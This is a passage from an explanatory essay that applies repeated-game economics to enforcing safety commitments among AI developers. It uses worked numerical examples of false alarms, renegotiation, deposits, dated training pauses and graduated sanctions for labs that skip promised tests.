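A smaller penalty for developers that report their own breaches would also help. Suppose A loses 4 per round if others discover the breach and 2.2 if it reports the breach first. Its expected loss from staying silent is 2.4 per round, so A does better to report, though it still loses more than the 2 it gained.

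The company in the earlier example has $35 billion in annual revenue and gains $350 million by skipping a test. If it skipped the test for three releases and had a 60% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $1.75 billion, or about 18 days' revenue.

### Price wars that nobody caused

A mistaken punishment does more damage when the penalty is large. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in cartels, whose members limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price could mean that a rival has cheated or just that demand has fallen.

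In their model, the firms respond to any price below a set level by producing more for a fixed time, and then go back to limiting production. This makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to raise production when the price falls too low, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

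AI developers that relied on racing back would have the same problem. Suppose the evidence wrongly points to a breach in 5% of rounds when both developers restrain, and correctly points to one in 60% of rounds when one of them skimps. After each alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, skimping is unprofitable only if

0.9 × (0.60 − 0.05) × (V − W) ≥ 2,

where V is the value of a future that starts with restraint and W the value of one that starts with a race. If races last two rounds, V − W is about 3.5 and the left side is only 1.7. Three-round races raise V − W to about 4.8 and the left side to 2.4, which is enough. The developers then restrain for 20 rounds on average before a false alarm sets off a three-round race. Outsiders suffer an average harm of 30/23, or 1.3, per round, even though neither developer ever cheats.

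The harm from a price war can also end sooner than the harm from an AI race. Prices recover when the cartel cuts production again, but developers that stop racing still have the more capable models they built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger therefore continues during a pause until safety catches up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant 0.9 per unit of time and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If two firms race by mistake for a tenth of a time unit and then pause, safety needs another tenth to catch up. The chance of disaster over the whole period is about 16%, and half of the exposure comes after the race ends.

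A race started by mistake may also never end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three labs that race with three that follow a common rule. The rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 5.8%, or from an assumed 25% to 3.8%. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a real race would be. But under these assumptions, a false alarm with a one-in-ten chance of starting a permanent race would add about 7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if the full-speed risk is 75%, and about 2 if it is 25%.

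Mistakenly rebuking or fining a developer does much less damage than mistakenly racing back. The critic can withdraw the rebuke, and whoever collected the fine can repay it with interest, though the developer may not win back every customer.

### How strong the evidence should be

Punishing mildly when the evidence is weak is usually inefficient, as the economist David Pearce explains in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). It separates good conduct from bad less well than punishing more harshly on stronger evidence.

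The table shows this with invented error rates. A penalty deters skimping only to the extent that skimping makes the penalty more likely, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 2 divided by the gap between the first two columns. In the last row, an audit follows each alarm, confirming 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirming 5% of false alarms.

| When the penalty applies | Chance if A skimps | Chance if A restrains | Penalty needed | Expected loss per round for a careful developer |
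|---|---|---|---|---|
| On strong evidence | 60% | 5% | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| On weak evidence | 80% | 20% | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| On weak evidence confirmed by an audit | 72% | 1% | 2.8 | 0.03, plus the cost of audits |

Relaxing the standard of evidence reduces the necessary penalty only slightly but more than triples a careful developer's expected loss. An audit works much better. Even if each audit lowers A's payoff by 0.1, a careful developer's total expected loss is only about 0.05 per round, assuming the auditor doesn't repeat the mistake that caused the original alarm. When evidence is weak, it is therefore better to investigate than to impose a small penalty.

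### Why both sides would call off a race

Even when A really has skimped, B may want to drop the punishment, because both would gain. An agreement to drop it is called renegotiation. In the one-round example, each gets 1 per round while they race and 3 if they stop. A can skimp, collect 5 and then suggest skipping the punishment. If B agrees, A ends up 2 better off than if it had not skimped.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the chance to renegotiate makes threats such as the grim trigger implausible. The threat passes the usual test of credibility because neither developer can gain by leaving a race on its own. But both can gain by leaving together, and if they believed before the breach that restraint could last, one breach gives them no obvious reason to stop believing it. Farrell and Maskin therefore require that no stage of an agreement leave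 both developers worse off than another stage would. A grim trigger fails this requirement because the race is worse for both than restraint.

The argument about renegotiation assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. In practice, B may learn from A's breach, for example, that A cares less about the future than B had thought. B might then refuse to forgive because it expects A to cheat again. Renegotiation is a bigger problem when B thinks A made a one-off mistake.

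An agreement could try to discourage offers to drop a punishment. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a player that makes such an offer can end up worse off for making it, while the player that refuses gains. This might work for formal offers, but executives can also agree in private to drop the punishment.

Developers can call off a race most easily at the start, but that is also when forgiving a developer that cut corners most weakens the threat of punishment. Once developers are far above the safety threshold, they may no longer want to call off the race, even though outsiders most need them to at that point.

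### Letting the victim gain

A punishment survives renegotiation if the punisher prefers it to forgiveness. In Farrell and Maskin's solution for games like this one, the offender cooperates while the victim defects. In the table, the offender A restrains for a round while B skimps, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Both then return to restraint. B has no reason to forgive A, because it would then get only 3.

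A single bad round deters A if the 2 it gains by skimping is no more than the 3 it loses in the next round:

2 ≤ 3δ, and therefore δ ≥ 2/3.

A must also be willing to accept its punishment, since it could skimp during the bad round and get 1 instead of 0. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that restarting the punishment can be enough to prevent this. If A skimps, it gains 1 now but loses the 3 it would have received when restraint resumed. With one bad round, A accepts the punishment if 3δ ≥ 1. With two, restraint resumes a round later, so the condition is 3δ² ≥ 1.

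| Length of the punishment | Discount factor that deters skimping | Discount factor at which A submits | Discount factor needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two rounds | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Three rounds | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A longer punishment deters developer A more but also makes it less willing to accept the punishment. Two rounds work best here. With three rounds, A needs more patience than with one, because the return to restraint is too far away.

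Joseph Farrell had conjectured that only constant defection could survive renegotiation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in the table. Eric van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), using punishments that benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin acknowledged in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that cooperation is possible at the same discount factors whether or not the players can renegotiate.

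In the example, that means a discount factor as low as 1/2, the same as for a grim trigger. A punishment of exactly one or two rounds can't quite achieve this, but one of random length can. At a discount factor of 1/2, a coin toss after each bad round could decide whether A faces another, and A would be just willing to show restraint and to accept the punishment.

In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a faulty step in one of Farrell and Maskin's more general proofs and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The figures here come directly from the payoffs, so they don't depend on that proof.

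According to CERF (2025), a finance research centre at Cambridge, renegotiation "has no bite" in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players don't need an inefficient punishment. That is true for the players, but the solution harms outsiders because B has to skimp. One round of skimping by B does them a harm of 4, on top of the 4 from A's breach. The two-round version does a further 8, nearly as much as a round of racing.

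### Paying instead of skimping

A can compensate B by paying it 3 before the next round, in which neither skimps on safety. A ends that round with 0, as in the one-round punishment. B ends it with 6, more than the 5 it would get by skimping, and outsiders suffer no harm. The payment deters A at the same discount factor of 2/3.

A still needs a reason to pay. If A refuses and B responds by racing in the same round, A gets at most 1 and still owes 3 in the next round. By refusing, A therefore gains at most 1 now and loses 3 later, so it pays if its discount factor is at least 1/3.

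B might be tempted to drop the debt instead of racing. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013), which divides each round into a payment stage and a play stage, treats the moment when parties can renegotiate as crucial. Suppose B can forgive A after it has refused to pay but before either chooses how to develop. By forgiving, B gets 3 now and 3 in the next round. By racing and collecting later, it gets 1 and then 6. Insisting on payment is at least as good when

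1 + 6δ ≥ 3 + 3δ, and therefore δ ≥ 2/3.

So the arrangement holds at 2/3 even if B can change its mind at that late stage.

This arrangement fails if B can't respond in time. Suppose A refuses to pay and skimps while B is still restraining. A gets 5 in that round instead of 0, and the most it can lose by paying a round later is 3δ, which is less than 5 however patient A is. A therefore gains by refusing, and it can refuse again in every later round. Since developers can rarely detect and answer a breach at once, a promise to pay afterwards isn't enough.

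A deposit solves this problem. A pays it while still in good standing, and someone else holds it. If an investigation establishes a breach, A loses the deposit without having to agree. For the three-round breach with a 60% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be at least 10 before discounting.

If the deposit covers only one penalty, A has nothing more to lose after paying it until it tops up the account, so it would be safer to require enough for two. The holder could invest the money and pay A the interest, so the main cost would be the extra A could have earned by using the money itself. If that came to 5% of the deposit per round, a deposit of 20 would cost A 1 per round. Mutual restraint is worth 2 more per round to A than mutual skimping, so joining would still be worthwhile if the alternative were a race. But if A expected the others to restrain themselves anyway, it would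 do better not to join, so customers, investors or a regulator may have to insist on the deposit.

If the penalty is paid to B, B has a reason to insist on it but also a reason to make false accusations. If it is paid to a fund for safety research, B has less reason to accuse A falsely, but A could offer B less than the penalty to withdraw a true complaint. The best arrangement may be to pay the fund and let neither developer stop an investigation.

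Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) give some theoretical support for keeping the scheme simple. They studied repeated dealings in which players can pay each other, including cases where players can't observe each other's conduct perfectly. In these settings, steady conduct backed by "stick and carrot" penalties, in which better terms follow a harsh phase, can achieve any result that a more complicated equilibrium can.

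### Terms a developer could accept

A developer could write such a penalty into its contracts with customers and suppliers, or a regulator could include it in a settlement. Rivals that negotiated it among themselves would run into the problems with competition law. Suppose A promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and didn't. The terms might be these:

- A stops training more capable models for 10 weeks from a stated date.
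- An outside auditor examines what A skipped, for how long, and who approved it.
- The auditor publishes its findings within six weeks, leaving out only details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.
- A forfeits part of its deposit for each month that the breach lasted.
- A may resume training after 10 weeks if it has run the missing tests, published the results, fixed any serious faults they revealed and refilled the deposit.

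The length of the pause is calculated the same way as a fine. If skipping the test saved A six weeks and others had a 60% chance of noticing, A has to lose at least 10 weeks (6 ÷ 0.6). The pause has to cover training as well as releases, or A could spend the time building an even more capable model. It needn't stop A from running safety tests, or from serving existing customers unless the model already on sale is dangerous.

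A pause by the offender also lets a rival catch up without racing. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold again rises at half the firms' full speed, and one firm races in secret for a time *L* before its rival finds out. The firm is then *L*/2 ahead of both its rival and the threshold. If it pauses while the rival keeps to the safe pace, both the rival and the threshold catch up after another *L*. The danger continues until then, but neither firm adds to it.

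The date gives A something to work towards, and the conditions stop it from simply waiting out the pause. If A hasn't met the conditions by that date, the pause continues. If A trains in secret during the pause, the 10 weeks start again, as in Abreu's scheme. An outside evaluator should be able to confirm whether A has met each condition. Anyone can check whether A has published a test result, but a condition such as "A must regain the industry's trust" would let a rival prolong the punishment indefinitely.

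A also needs a way to challenge a mistaken finding. The holder of the deposit could keep the disputed money until an independent panel rules, and return it with interest if A wins. Nobody can return lost training time, so it would be fairer to delay the pause until the ruling. But if the missing tests might reveal a serious danger, A should stop immediately, as a precaution. If the tests then showed that the model was safe and the panel cleared A, A would have lost a few weeks of training, which is much less than the harm that continuing might have caused.

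### Starting small and escalating

A 10-week pause is too harsh for some breaches. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that managed to share pastures, forests or irrigation systems for generations tended to use graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules on common land might demand only some sake, but the village could banish the worst offenders.

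Ostrom thought a small penalty could be enough for someone who had broken a rule by mistake or in an emergency. It also reassured everyone else that rule-breakers were still getting caught. A harsh penalty in such a case might only make the person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

When people can mistake an innocent delay for a deliberate breach, identical penalties for both are wasteful and hard to defend. In Abreu's theory, players don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime", because the same punishment can follow any breach by a given player. But the theory assumes that players know what the others have done.

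AI developers can't copy the villages' approach exactly, because a developer's first serious breach could be catastrophic, whereas taking firewood too early does limited damage. Giving only a warning for a first offence would also let every developer skimp once without penalty and gain 2. The mildest response should therefore be for breaches that bring the developer no real advantage. The penalty for any other breach, even a first one, has to outweigh the gain.

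| Finding | Penalty | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| A developer ran the promised tests but published the results late | Public notice and a small fine for each day of delay | Publish the results |
| It skipped a promised test for the first time and reported this itself | Reduced forfeit and a pause until it has run the test | Publish the test results and refill the deposit |
| It skipped a test and others found out | Full forfeit, an outside audit and a dated pause | Meet all the terms above |
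| It skipped another test within two years, or hid evidence | A larger forfeit, a longer pause and a report to the regulator | Meet the same terms and publish results on time for the next two releases |
| It refused the audit or broke the pause | Loss of the whole deposit, and suppliers withhold new models and computing capacity | Accept the audit and begin the pause again |

The penalties don't have to be applied in the order of the rows. A developer that hides evidence of a dangerous model should face the heavier penalties straight away, even if it has never broken a promise. If it defies the last of these penalties, the remaining option is a court order to stop, because racing back would punish outsiders for the developer's refusal.
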